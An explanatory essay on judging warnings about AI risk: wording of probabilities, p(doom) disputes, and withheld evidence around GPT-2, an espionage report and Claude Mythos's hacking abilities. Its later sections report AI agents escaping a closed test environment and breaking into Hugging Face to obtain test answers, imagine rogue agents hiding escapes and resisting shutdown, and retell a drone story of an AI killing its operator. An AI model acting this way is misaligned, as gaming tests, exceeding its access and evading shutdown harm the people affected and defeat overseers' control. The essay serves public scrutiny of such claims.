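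A claim that can be checked can still have weak evidence behind it. Jones (2026) wrote in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* that there was no evidence for recursive self-improvement. That goes a little too far. Coxon told the council that AI now writes most of the code at AI companies and that people no longer check it very carefully. If he is right, AI already helps to build AI, though people may still decide what to build. A critic can then ask how AI would get from there to improving itself without people, which is more useful to argue about than whether AI "could" kill us.

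### "Likely" and "more than 10%"

Speakers often prefer words to numbers because words sound more modest, but people read very different probabilities into the same word. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate science for governments, uses "very likely" for a chance above 90%, "likely" for one above 66%, "unlikely" for one below 33% and "very unlikely" for one below 10%. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) showed people sentences from the panel's reports and asked what probabilities the sentences were meant to convey. The answers often differed from the panel's definitions, even when participants could look these up.

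Budescu and colleagues later repeated the work in 24 countries and 17 languages for *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014). Lay readers again took the words to mean something closer to 50% than the panel intended. Printing the numerical range beside the word brought readers closer to the intended meaning and helped them distinguish between the terms.

If people read warnings about AI in the same way, describing risks in words will make unlikely ones seem more likely than they are and likely ones less likely. An expert who calls extinction "very unlikely" and means 2% may leave his audience thinking of 20%. If he calls a rise in fraud "very likely" and means 95%, they may think of 70%. The word "could" is worse because it has no agreed range.

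Numbers can also be misreported. Scripps News' *‘Gambling with our lives’* reported that Hubinger thought the chance was *under* 10%, perhaps because somebody misread the ">" sign. Jones dropped the sign and gave the chance as 10%. It is safer to write "more than one chance in ten (over 10%)", because a journalist would have to misread both versions to get it wrong.

Speakers may also fear that admitting how unsure they are will lose them the audience's trust. Van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, with five experiments and 5,780 participants. Some participants read only a figure on a topic such as immigration or global warming. Others also read that the figure was uncertain, either in words or as a numerical range. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figure and its source fell only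 a little, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants to say "15%, and I could defend anything from 10% to 25%". But the earlier figures described facts that someone had tried to measure, so readers could assume that the range came from the measurement. A range around a personal guess about the end of humanity may strike people as honest, or as a sign that the speaker has no idea. An experiment could test this by showing different groups Hubinger's claim with "could", with a single number, or with a range.

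### The dispute over p(doom)

Even if a number conveys exactly what a speaker thinks, his opinion may be very unreliable. Narayanan, the critic who changed his mind about distraction, and Sayash Kapoor argue this in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes, and an astronomer can use the laws of motion to calculate whether an asteroid will hit the Earth. For extinction by AI there are no earlier cases and no such theory, so forecasters have only personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor add that we can't tell who is good at judging events this rare, because a good record on elections or wars doesn't show skill at forecasting extinction. They conclude that governments shouldn't base policy on these numbers.

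The newsletter Big Technology similarly called the risk described in the September warnings "completely unquantifiable" and objected that a percentage makes guesswork seem mathematical. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* also warned that Hubinger's figure was a personal estimate, not a measurement, and noted that some serious researchers put the risk at effectively zero.

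The published figures are for different events, so averaging them would not give the probability of any one event. Axios lists a 10% to 20% chance of extinction from Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton beside Amodei's 25% for things going badly. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind employee, told the New York hearing that he put the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three". People might survive a takeover, so Turner's figure can be higher than Hinton's without the two men disagreeing.

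Defenders of p(doom) answer that people who avoid numbers still have to guess. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy told the reviewers of one report that even rough probabilities were better than words such as "plausible" or "significant risk". It explained such probabilities with a choice between two bets, one paying $10,000 if Kanye West becomes the next president and the other paying the same if a ten-sided die comes up 1. Someone who would choose the die thinks West's chance is below 10%. A bet on extinction wouldn't work, since nobody would be alive to collect the money. But Hubinger can still ask himself whether he finds extinction more likely than rolling a 1, and his listeners would learn more from his answer than from the word "could".

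The space shuttle offers some evidence for both sides. Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, recalls that NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophic failure, while its engineers estimated about 1 in 100 launches. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. The managers' number looked scientific but was far too low, as critics of p(doom) would expect. The engineers' guess was rough but good enough to show that the managers had underestimated the danger. However, the engineers knew how rockets fail and could examine the parts, whereas Hubinger is talking about a system that doesn't exist.

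A p(doom) figure should be labelled as a guess. The critics are right that it is not a measurement, and a government that multiplied it by the value of eight billion lives would get a meaningless result. But replacing the number with "could" would only hide the guess. Even Big Technology thought it unwise to dismiss the fears completely, which implies a probability high enough to matter. A listener who hears "my guess is 15%" can ask why it isn't 1%.

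The audience may still hear the guess as something firmer. Axios points out that a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand inside a lab for enormous uncertainty, but almost nobody outside would board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing. Field found that experts also disagree widely, so a speaker who quotes one person's figure should say whose it is and mention that others give much lower ones.

At the October hearing, the council's speaker, Julie Menin, asked the companies to quantify the worst case. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI answered, "I don't know," according to Dugan's *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*. She added that it made no difference whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none of these was remotely acceptable. This is a sensible answer if the decision would be the same at all three levels. The Indian Express' *NYC Council hearing on AI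 risks* also quotes her as saying that developers shouldn't train models without an extremely strong case that they can control them. To make that case, OpenAI would have to show that the chance is well below 1%, so it still needs an estimate for each model before training. Such an estimate is more useful to a regulator than a p(doom) for the whole industry.

### Why a quiet year settles little

A year in which nothing terrible happens is almost no evidence against a forecast of a 10% chance of disaster in ten years. Even so, if nothing terrible happens before September 2027, sceptics will probably say that Hubinger was wrong, just as Jones argues that earlier alarms about AI have not come true.

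If the danger is the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years means a yearly chance of about 1.05%, because a 98.95% chance of surviving each year gives about a 90% chance of surviving all ten. A sceptic who gives 1% for the decade expects about 0.1% a year. A quiet year therefore had a probability of 99.9% on the sceptic's estimate and 98.95% on Hubinger's. The ratio is about 1.01, so a quiet year shifts the odds towards the sceptic by only about 1%.

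The next table shows how much a listener should still believe the warner if nothing happens, assuming he began by thinking the warner and the sceptic were equally likely to be right.

| Warner's chance of extinction within ten years | Belief in the warner after one quiet year | After ten quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 49.8% | 47.6% |
| 50% | 48.3% | 33.6% |
| 90% | 44.3% | 9.2% |

Even if the whole decade passed without extinction, the listener would have hardly any reason to side with the sceptic against Hubinger, while someone who had predicted extinction with 90% confidence would have lost almost all credibility as a forecaster. The first year may be even less informative than the table suggests. Hubinger considers present models a low risk, so he presumably expects most of the danger later in the decade. In that case, he and the sceptic make nearly the same prediction for next year.

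Ten quiet years would hardly count against a forecast of 10%, and the speaker couldn't claim in 2036 that they showed he was right either. The forecast is precise, but nobody can usefully test it by waiting, which should bother people who give such warnings.

### Signs that would come earlier

Both sides can check the warning by forecasting an event that would happen sooner if it were right. Suppose Hubinger thinks there is a 60% chance that within two years an AI system will escape onto outside computers and keep running for a month while its developer tries to shut it down, and the sceptic thinks the chance is 15%. These figures are invented, but two people who disagree about extinction could easily agree to write down similar ones.

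If the event happens, a listener who started with 50% confidence in Hubinger's view should raise it to 80%, because Hubinger gave the event a 60% chance and the sceptic gave it 15%. If it doesn't happen, the listener should drop to 32%, because Hubinger gave that outcome 40% and the sceptic gave it 85%. The listener would learn much more from watching for this event for two years than from waiting ten years for extinction.

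The two sides must disagree about whether the sign will appear. Coxon told the council that something like the Hugging Face break-in would "probably happen again" one day. Most sceptics would agree, so another break-in wouldn't help anyone choose between the two sides. The sign also has to be a step towards the feared event. More deepfakes would show that AI is getting better at making videos, but not that it is slipping out of control.

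Outsiders also need to be able to see it. A good score on a company's own alignment test is a poor sign of safety. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the council that the agents that broke into Hugging Face had scored reasonably well on such tests, and that OpenAI took days to notice the break-in.

Cotra worries that future groups of rogue agents could hide their activity better and that companies could hide the problem without fixing it. If so, two years without a reported escape might only mean that nobody noticed one. A speaker who believes this can allow for hidden escapes when making the forecast. If only half of escapes would become public, Hubinger's chance of a *public* escape falls to 30% and the sceptic's to 7.5%. The listener would then go from 50% to 43% if no escape became public, instead of to 32%, and would still go to 80% if one did. A speaker who first brings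 up hidden escapes after the two years have passed is making an excuse, and the listener should go down to 32%.

Coxon came close to naming an early sign when he told The Wall Street Journal that by the end of 2027 "things could be out of control already", as International Business Times Australia reported. To make the claim testable, he would need to replace "could" with a probability and say what "out of control" would look like. People could then check on 1 January 2028 whether it had happened. If it had not, his forecasts for the end of the decade would deserve less weight, though extinction by then would still be possible.

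### A small chance of a very large harm

Huw Price, a philosopher at Cambridge, thinks a danger can be worth spending time on even if nobody can measure its probability. His slogan "big bang, low bar" means that the greater the possible harm, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Extinction is about the greatest harm possible, so even a tiny chance of it deserves attention, and some leading AI researchers think the chance is not tiny. Price concludes that anyone who wants to dismiss the danger has to show that it is extremely improbable. He accuses the journal *Nature* of failing to do so in a 2023 editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday.

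Price's argument depends on how bad it would be to be wrong in each direction. He borrows two examples from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency doctors examine many patients who turn out not to have had a heart attack, because missing a real one is much worse. Criminal courts let some guilty people go, because convicting an innocent person is worse. Doctors and courts set their standard of proof according to the mistake they most want to avoid, and neither is irrational to do so.

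Price suggests using commercial aviation as a rough guide to how low the risk should be. There are about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one per 10 million flights. He treats this as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk for a technology that could kill everyone. But this is a risk *per flight*, and it is unclear what counts as a flight in AI. If each new model counts as one and developers release a hundred a year, the limit would be about 1 in 100,000 a year. If the whole future of AI counts as a single flight, the limit would be 1 in 10 million in total.

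The main objection is that nobody could show that an untested technology is this safe, so anyone could demand a serious hearing by inventing a big enough disaster. If a man announces that next month's phone update will drive everyone on Earth mad, for example, we can't prove that the chance is below 1 in 10 million. Philosophers call a version of this problem *Pascal's mugging*, after a story about a mugger who has no weapon but promises an enormous reward for your wallet, and a larger one if you doubt him.

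Price takes the objection seriously and gives two answers. The first is that we have to rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm, which would rule out the man with the phone update. The second is that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny. The second answer isn't much help, because the man can claim 10% as easily as one in a billion, and critics of p(doom) dispute whether the claimed probabilities mean anything.

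The argument depends on expertise, and Price admits that there are major figures on both sides. He also grants that the engineers who warned NASA before it lost the shuttle *Challenger* had designed the part that failed, while today's AI researchers have a much less direct link to the feared system. Experts can know a lot about building models without being good at predicting what a superintelligence would do. But they know enough to meet the low bar for a hearing.

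Actions with serious downsides should have to meet a higher bar. A small chance of catastrophe can justify reading an argument or paying for a test, because neither takes much time or money. A ban on better models could delay useful medicines or let a less careful country get ahead, which might itself lead to a catastrophe. Coxon says people at Anthropic race because they fear what would happen if someone else got there first. They could use Price's principle to defend the race, just as Coxon could use it to defend a ban. When either choice could lead to catastrophe, we have to compare the probabilities.

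Price's principle therefore gives us good reason to listen to a warning, but little reason to obey it. The person giving the warning should then have to name an early sign of the danger. The man with the phone update would either refuse or be wrong within a month. Coxon has relevant experience and a reason for expecting AI to become more dangerous, which is more than enough to justify hearing him out. Before the council considers anything as drastic as a ban, it should ask him what he expects to see by the end of 2027, and what he would conclude if he didn't see it.

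## Judging a warning whose evidence is withheld

Coxon could describe an early sign of danger without revealing any secrets. This is harder for a developer that finds a danger in its own tests, because its proof may also show attackers how to cause harm. *Withheld evidence* is evidence that a speaker says exists but does not publish, for reasons of safety, confidentiality or commerce. Listeners have to judge such a warning within days, while the evidence comes out over months, if at all. But AI companies have given warnings like this since 2019, so we can compare some of them with what people learned later.

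### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that continued whatever text a user typed. Its best-known sample was a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, which OpenAI said took the model ten tries. The company published a paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model and its training data because it feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam. It said it wasn't sure this was the right decision.

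Anima Anandkumar, who then directed machine learning research at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and making its work impossible to reproduce. Outsiders could try the small model, but they couldn't find out how much better the large one was at writing propaganda.

OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model on 5 November. By then two researchers from Brown University had published their own copy, built with about $50,000 worth of computing. Withholding the model therefore delayed public access to one like it by about six months.

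OpenAI's follow-up, also from November 2019, supported part of the warning. Readers rated the credibility of the full model's texts at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.07 for a version less than a quarter of its size, and outside researchers found that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. But OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Sceptics can fairly say that the predicted harm did not arrive in those nine months, though OpenAI can reply that it withheld the strongest version for nearly all of that time. Neither side can prove its case, because OpenAI did not say in its warning how much spam to expect or by when.

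### The espionage report of November 2025

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers whom it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its programming tool, Claude Code, against about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. It estimated that the AI had done 80% to 90% of the work. Anthropic did not name the victims or publish indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as internet addresses, that other companies could look for in their own records. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, was among those who criticised the lack of indicators. The omission is hard to justify as protection against an information hazard, since indicators mostly help defenders, although spies can also learn from them what investigators know. Anthropic said it had informed affected organisations and the authorities, who could check parts of the story that the public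 could not. But only Anthropic had the full records of what Claude did. The day after publication, it corrected its statement that the AI had made thousands of requests per second to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second". Outsiders might have found the original figure implausible, but they could not have worked out the right one.

### What Anthropic said about Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that the model had already found thousands of high-severity flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic warned that once such abilities spread, the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe".

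The company described a few of the flaws in full. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explain how it worked in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. Computers number the data they send each other, and the numbers restart from zero after reaching a maximum. An attacker could send a number so far outside the expected range that OpenBSD's checks treated it as both below one limit and above a higher one. The system then deleted the only item in a list, tried to attach something to it, and crashed. A competent programmer can check this account against the code.

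Carlini and colleagues also asked Mythos and Anthropic's previous best model, Opus 4.6, to turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos succeeded 181 times.

The company withheld almost everything else. More than 99% of the flaws had no patch (a correction to the software), and publishing them would have shown attackers where to break in. Carlini and colleagues conceded that withholding the details made some of their claims "difficult to verify". They published hashes, short codes that can later prove a document existed in April and has not changed since, but not that its contents are correct.

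Anthropic also withheld the model itself from all but eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It wanted to give defenders time to repair their systems before attackers had anything similar. Searching OpenBSD a thousand times had cost less than $20,000, so if Anthropic was right about the model, many criminals could have afforded to use it.

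### Khlaaf's objections

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objected that Anthropic had not compared Mythos with existing automated security tools or said how often the model raised false alarms. AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin* also quotes her as saying that Anthropic kept experts from checking its claims by not giving the model even a limited release for independent evaluation.

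False alarms matter because a model that reports 10,000 flaws, 9,000 of them imaginary, could do a software project more harm than good. Cloudflare, one of Anthropic's partners, writes that models report bugs whether or not the code has any, and that people then have to spend time dismissing the false ones. It nevertheless found Mythos a clear improvement.

For errors in how a program handles memory, another tool can automatically confirm that a crash is real, and Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic found no false alarms in the video software FFmpeg. But they gave no false-alarm rate for the findings as a whole, and they compared Mythos mainly with Anthropic's own models. flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* adds that the 244-page technical document published with the model contains no count of the unknown flaws.

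Another weak point was the limited amount of human review, which Tom's Hardware emphasised in *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch*. Human experts had checked 198 reports. They agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases and were within one level of it in 98%. Carlini and colleagues estimated that, if these results held for the remaining reports, there would be more than a thousand critical flaws and thousands of high-severity ones. But Anthropic had sent reviewers the flaws that looked most severe, so the results could not establish how reliable the other ratings were. A random sample of the same size could have been large enough for such an estimate.

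Anthropic had a good reason to withhold the details of unrepaired flaws. That reason doesn't apply to a false-alarm rate or a comparison with other tools, because an attacker couldn't use either to break in. Khlaaf's criticism was therefore sound even if every flaw on Anthropic's secret list was real.

### What the British institute tested

The AI Security Institute, a British government body, had early access to Mythos and ran its own tests. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. The institute also built a simulated company network and asked models to take it over, a 32-step task that it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared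 with 16 for Opus 4.6.

According to UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It’s Hyped Up to Be?*, Mythos solved more than 85% of the institute's easier, apprentice-level tasks, but several rivals did about as well.

The simulated network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, poorly defended company networks once it had access to them, but could not say for sure whether it could attack well-defended ones. Mythos failed a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment, though it got stuck on the ordinary computers in that simulation. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a month later a newer version solved the company network in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3 of 10.

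These tests are the best early evidence that Mythos could do something new, because the institute chose the tasks and had nothing to sell. But it did not examine the thousands of flaws, so a journalist would have been wrong to cite its results as confirming that number.

### One flaw in curl

Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a program for transferring data that runs on phones, cars and televisions. He accepted an offer of access to the AI model Mythos, but after a delay someone else ran it on curl's code and sent him a report listing five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) recounts that his team spent hours on them and decided that three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real vulnerability of low severity. He concluded that the hype about the model had been "primarily marketing". Other AI tools had already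 led to between 200 and 300 repairs in curl over eight to ten months.

Stenberg added that this was only one program and that Mythos might do much better on others. Few programs have been searched for flaws by as many people and tools as curl, and earlier tools had already found the easy ones. The search was not exhaustive either. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that a community effort afterwards found 18 flaws of low or medium severity, one of them 25 years old. So Stenberg's experience shows that "confirmed" in a Mythos report did not mean that a person had confirmed the flaw, but it doesn't show how many of the thousands were real.

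### The numbers six weeks and five months later

Anthropic had promised a public report within 90 days and published an update after 45, again under the title *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic said its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their software. It had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read. The model flagged 23,019 flaws in them and rated 6,202 as high or critical.

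Reviewers, most of them at six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real, which finally gave Khlaaf something close to a false-alarm rate. They also confirmed that 1,094 (62.4%) were of high or critical severity. If the 89% agreement from April had held, about 1,560 would have kept that rating. Applying the 62.4% rate to all 6,202, Anthropic projected nearly 3,900 severe flaws in open-source code. That projection still supported the claim of "thousands", although the model had overrated the severity of many flaws.

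Developers had patched only 75 of the 530 severe flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic said that many of the flaws were still within the usual 90-day window, that volunteers could not keep up, and that some had asked it to slow down. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) called the data fishy and objected that the company still expected people to trust it without the details.

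Nearly five months after the launch, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, went through the public ledger in which Anthropic lists what it has reported. He found entries for 2,736 of 26,153 claimed findings (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). Anthropic had withdrawn 245 of the entries. The ledger listed 202 flaws as fixed, while Anthropic's dashboard listed 421. Where both ratings were available, Claude had rated 91.5% of the flaws high or critical, while the software's maintainers had rated 51.3% that way.

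Because Anthropic had withdrawn more findings than developers had fixed, Garrity doubted its claim that 91.4% were real. His figures don't show whether the claim is true, because the withdrawn findings made up only 9% of the ledger and more than 2,000 others were awaiting a fix. His comparison of the severity ratings is a stronger criticism, since the maintainers' knowledge of their software gives their ratings more weight than the model's.

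Semgrep, another security company, eventually made the kind of comparison that Khlaaf had found missing. In Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos*, 80% of the flaws that Mythos reported were real, but it found only 13.9% of the flaws in the test. An older Claude model was equally precise and found 69% more flaws. However, Semgrep sells its own tool, it graded Mythos by a different method from the others, and Mythos was looking for many kinds of flaw at once.

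### Did the release prove that Anthropic had exaggerated?

On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, which it described as a Mythos-class model made safe for general use. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, had guessed in April that Mythos was "probably not as bad as they say" (Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*). He now thought he had proof, and wrote in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that the model had suddenly stopped being too dangerous to release, and that some of the same people had followed the same script of "scare, hype, release" with GPT-2.

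But the public did not get the ability that Anthropic had warned about. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that the company blocked Fable 5 from cybersecurity tasks and sent such requests to an older model. It separately offered a version without some of these safeguards, called Mythos 5. Anthropic had already written in April that it wanted to release models of this class widely once it had safeguards to block their most dangerous outputs.

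The timing gives Marcus a better argument. On 22 May Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent such models from causing severe harm. It released Fable 5 eighteen days later. Either it had improved its safeguards very quickly or it had been too pessimistic in May, and a customer could not tell which.

The American government also intervened, imposing export controls that required Anthropic to keep foreigners from using the two models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* explains that the company cut off everyone because it couldn't check its users' nationality. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Its decision to impose them shows that officials took the danger seriously, but officials can be wrong too.

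To show that Anthropic had exaggerated, Marcus would need evidence that Mythos *without* safeguards gave attackers little they didn't already have. The results from curl and Semgrep suggest that it added little for finding flaws, but the British institute's tests and the Firefox experiment suggest that it added more for carrying out attacks.

| What Anthropic claimed in April | What people learned later | Status |
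|---|---|---|
| Thousands of high-severity flaws | Reviewers confirmed 1,094 by 22 May, and Anthropic says its partners found over 10,000 more | Probably true, though much of the count is the company's own |
| Flaws in every major operating system and browser | Named examples include OpenBSD, FreeBSD, Linux and Firefox | Confirmed in part |
| Experts agreed exactly with 89% of its severity ratings | 62.4% of high or critical ratings held up in May, and Garrity found a wide gap with maintainers | Did not hold beyond the first sample |
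| Better at hacking than all but the most skilled people | AI Security Institute saw it take over a network that had no defenders | Open for well-defended systems |
| The fallout could be severe | Marcus notes that the world had not ended by June | Too vague to settle |

A careful listener in April could have concluded from the repaired flaws and the institute's tests that Mythos was a real advance, while withholding judgment on the claim of "thousands" until somebody had checked more than 198 reports. Several experts said something similar at the time. Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that Mythos was a big deal but unlikely to be the end of the world (*What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*).

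### How the story changed in retelling

Anthropic stated its main claim in two ways on the same page. Near the top, it wrote that Mythos had found thousands of severe flaws, "including some" in every major operating system and browser, which would be true if each had only one. Further down, it wrote of thousands of unknown flaws "in every major operating system and every major web browser", which a hurried reader might take to mean thousands in each. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's latest AI model identifies 'thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities'* used the second version in its headline. Scientific American wrote that Mythos had found critical faults in every widely used system, although Anthropic had called only "many" of the flaws critical and had not said where those were.

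The company also left out caveats when it summarised its own research. The announcement presents a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg as one of three impressive finds, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it. Carlini and colleagues wrote the same day that the flaw is not critical and would be hard to turn into an attack.

Journalists and critics have applied the phrase "too dangerous to release" to both GPT-2 and Mythos. OpenAI wrote in 2019 that it was withholding GPT-2 because of concerns about malicious uses, and that it wasn't sure this was right. Anthropic wrote that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available and would need better safeguards before releasing similar models. The phrase leaves out OpenAI's doubt and Anthropic's condition, and it makes any later release look like an admission that the warning was wrong.

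Journalists both overstated and understated the British institute's findings. Computing's headline, *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*, puts "unprecedented" in quotation marks, though the institute's post did not use the word. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reported that the model "can't reliably" attack hardened networks. The institute had said only that it didn't know whether it could, because it had not tested the model on any.

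Officials reacted as if the more alarming versions might be true. Reuters' *Analysis-Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated* (2026) reports that governments in several countries met banks to assess the risk, and that by early May the White House was considering rules for releasing new models. The headlines don't fully explain this reaction, since Anthropic had also been talking to American officials directly. But many security professionals thought the response was disproportionate. One early user told Reuters that AI had been finding more bugs than people could deal with for months, if not years, and that fixing them was the hard part. Isaac Evans, the head of Semgrep, called Mythos a real advance but saw "a really big communication gap between practitioners and policymakers".

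The fears also had some basis. On 11 May, Google said it had caught a major criminal group that had used AI to find a previously unknown flaw and was planning to exploit it on a large scale. It was the first such case Google had detected.

A story can also spread with no evidence behind it. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's head of AI testing, told a conference in London about a drone that earned points in a simulation for destroying missile sites. When its operator told it to spare a site, Hamilton said, the drone killed the operator. The Royal Aeronautical Society, which had organised the conference, included the story in its online summary, and news outlets around the world reported it. The Air Force denied running any such simulation. On 2 June the society added a correction to its summary, saying Hamilton had told it that he "mis-spoke" and that the story was a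 "thought experiment" from outside the military.

Hamilton still thought the outcome was plausible, and AI researchers worry about systems that find unintended ways to score points. But a thought experiment is an argument, and listeners who mistook it for a test result gave it far too much weight. A reporter could have prevented this by asking the Air Force when and where it ran the simulation.

### Questions to ask

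A lay reader can put most of the following questions to a company or a journalist without knowing how to program.

- *Did this happen, or could it happen?* Ask who ran the test, when, and on what. Hamilton's drone would not have survived this question.
- *Why does this particular fact have to stay secret?* Anthropic could justify hiding a flaw that nobody had repaired, but not its rate of false alarms. In the espionage case, it withheld traces that other companies could have used to protect themselves.
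- *How many cases has a person checked, and who picked them?* For Mythos the answer in April was 198, chosen from those that looked worst. Six weeks later, a larger check showed that the model often overrated its finds.
- *Could people already do this with something else?* Stenberg could answer this for curl because he had used other tools on the same code. With GPT-2, two outsiders answered it by building a copy.
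- *What did the outside testers look at?* The British institute tested whether Mythos could take over undefended networks. Neither Anthropic's supporters nor its critics can use that result to settle how many flaws it found.
- *When will the rest come out?* Anthropic set itself deadlines for publishing what lay behind its hashes, which allowed Garrity to go back and look. For the espionage report, readers had no such date to put in their diaries.
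- *What would show that the claim is wrong?* Khlaaf made the same demand of the extinction warnings in September 2026, in a comment on AI Now Institute's *Related Press* page. OpenAI could have said in 2019 how much misuse it expected from GPT-2, and the argument about whether it was right might be over by now.
- *What is the critic's evidence?* Schneier wrote that it was "just not true" that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do, but gave no data in that post. He may be right, as Semgrep's results suggest, but his readers had to take his word for it, which is what he had complained about in Anthropic.

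## Showing part of the evidence or letting outsiders check it

A speaker who can't publish all the evidence can still support a claim by giving numbers without the dangerous details, removing passages from a report, publishing the report later, briefing officials, or letting outsiders look at the records. OpenAI used some of these methods after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so we can compare what the public learned at each stage.

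### Five ways to show something

The developer whose model shut down a replica of a power grid in 9 of 20 attempts has options other than publishing the full records, which would show an attacker how to do it.

| Option | What a lay person can check | What he still takes on trust | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totals and error rates | Whether the numbers add up and agree with later counts | That the developer counted honestly and used a sensible definition | Very little, though a number can tell attackers that something is possible |
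| A redacted report | Where the gaps are, and whether the rest makes sense | That the gaps hide nothing that would change the conclusion | Weeks of arguing over cuts, and a risk that the remaining text gives clues |
| Publication after a delay, with a fingerprint | On the release date, that nobody has rewritten the report | That the contents are true and, until that date, everything | Almost no money, but months of waiting |
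| A briefing to officials | Who attended, if they say so, and what they do next | That the officials understood the evidence and would object if it was weak | Officials' time, the risk of a leak, and a public that stays in the dark |
| Outside evaluation | Who the evaluators are, their terms, and whether they contradict the developer | That they are competent and honest and saw all the relevant records | Staff time, computing, and the risk that secrets get out |

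Totals are easy to publish, but they depend on definitions. A developer that counts a ten-second flicker as a shutdown might report 15 successes instead of 9. Briefing officials privately gives the public the least information. If the officials then do nothing, people who weren't at the briefing can't tell whether the evidence was weak or the officials failed to act on it.

Delayed publication suits a danger that will pass, such as an unrepaired software flaw. But the developer could quietly rewrite its report in the meantime to fit what has happened since. A *cryptographic fingerprint*, or hash, exposes this, and Anthropic published hashes for its unrepaired findings from Claude Mythos Preview. The method has five steps:

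1. The developer finishes the report and adds a line of random letters and digits.
2. It runs the file through a free public program that turns any file into a short code. The same file always gives the same code, but changing one comma gives a completely different one. In practice, nobody can work back from the code to the file or write a second file with the same code.
3. It publishes the code somewhere it can't alter later, such as a newspaper advertisement.
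4. When the danger has passed, it publishes the whole file, including the random line.
5. A reader runs the same program on the file and compares the result with the code in the newspaper. If the two match, the file is the one the developer had when the advertisement appeared.

The random line keeps outsiders from guessing the result. If the file contained only the words "9 of 20", an outsider could try each of the 21 possible results in the program until one produced the same code.

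A dishonest developer could still fingerprint a false report. It could also lodge 21 codes, one for each possible result, and later reveal only the most flattering file. Readers should ask how many codes the developer has lodged and expect it to eventually reveal the file behind each one.

### What OpenAI said in July

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July that an AI agent had broken into its systems. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its own models were responsible. OpenAI had been running the models without the safeguards it uses for the public, giving them a set of hacking tests called ExploitGym on computers that were supposed to be closed off. According to OpenAI, the models found a way onto the internet and then into Hugging Face's servers to get the answers to the tests.

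OpenAI called the incident unprecedented. It also called its findings preliminary, which was fair because it had connected its agents to the break-in only the day before. It described the models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution" and said its own security team had discovered the activity. The post did not mention how many agents had taken part or that they had been in contact with one another, so a reader could easily have pictured one or two models going too far in a test. A week later OpenAI added that the models had used accounts on four other services.

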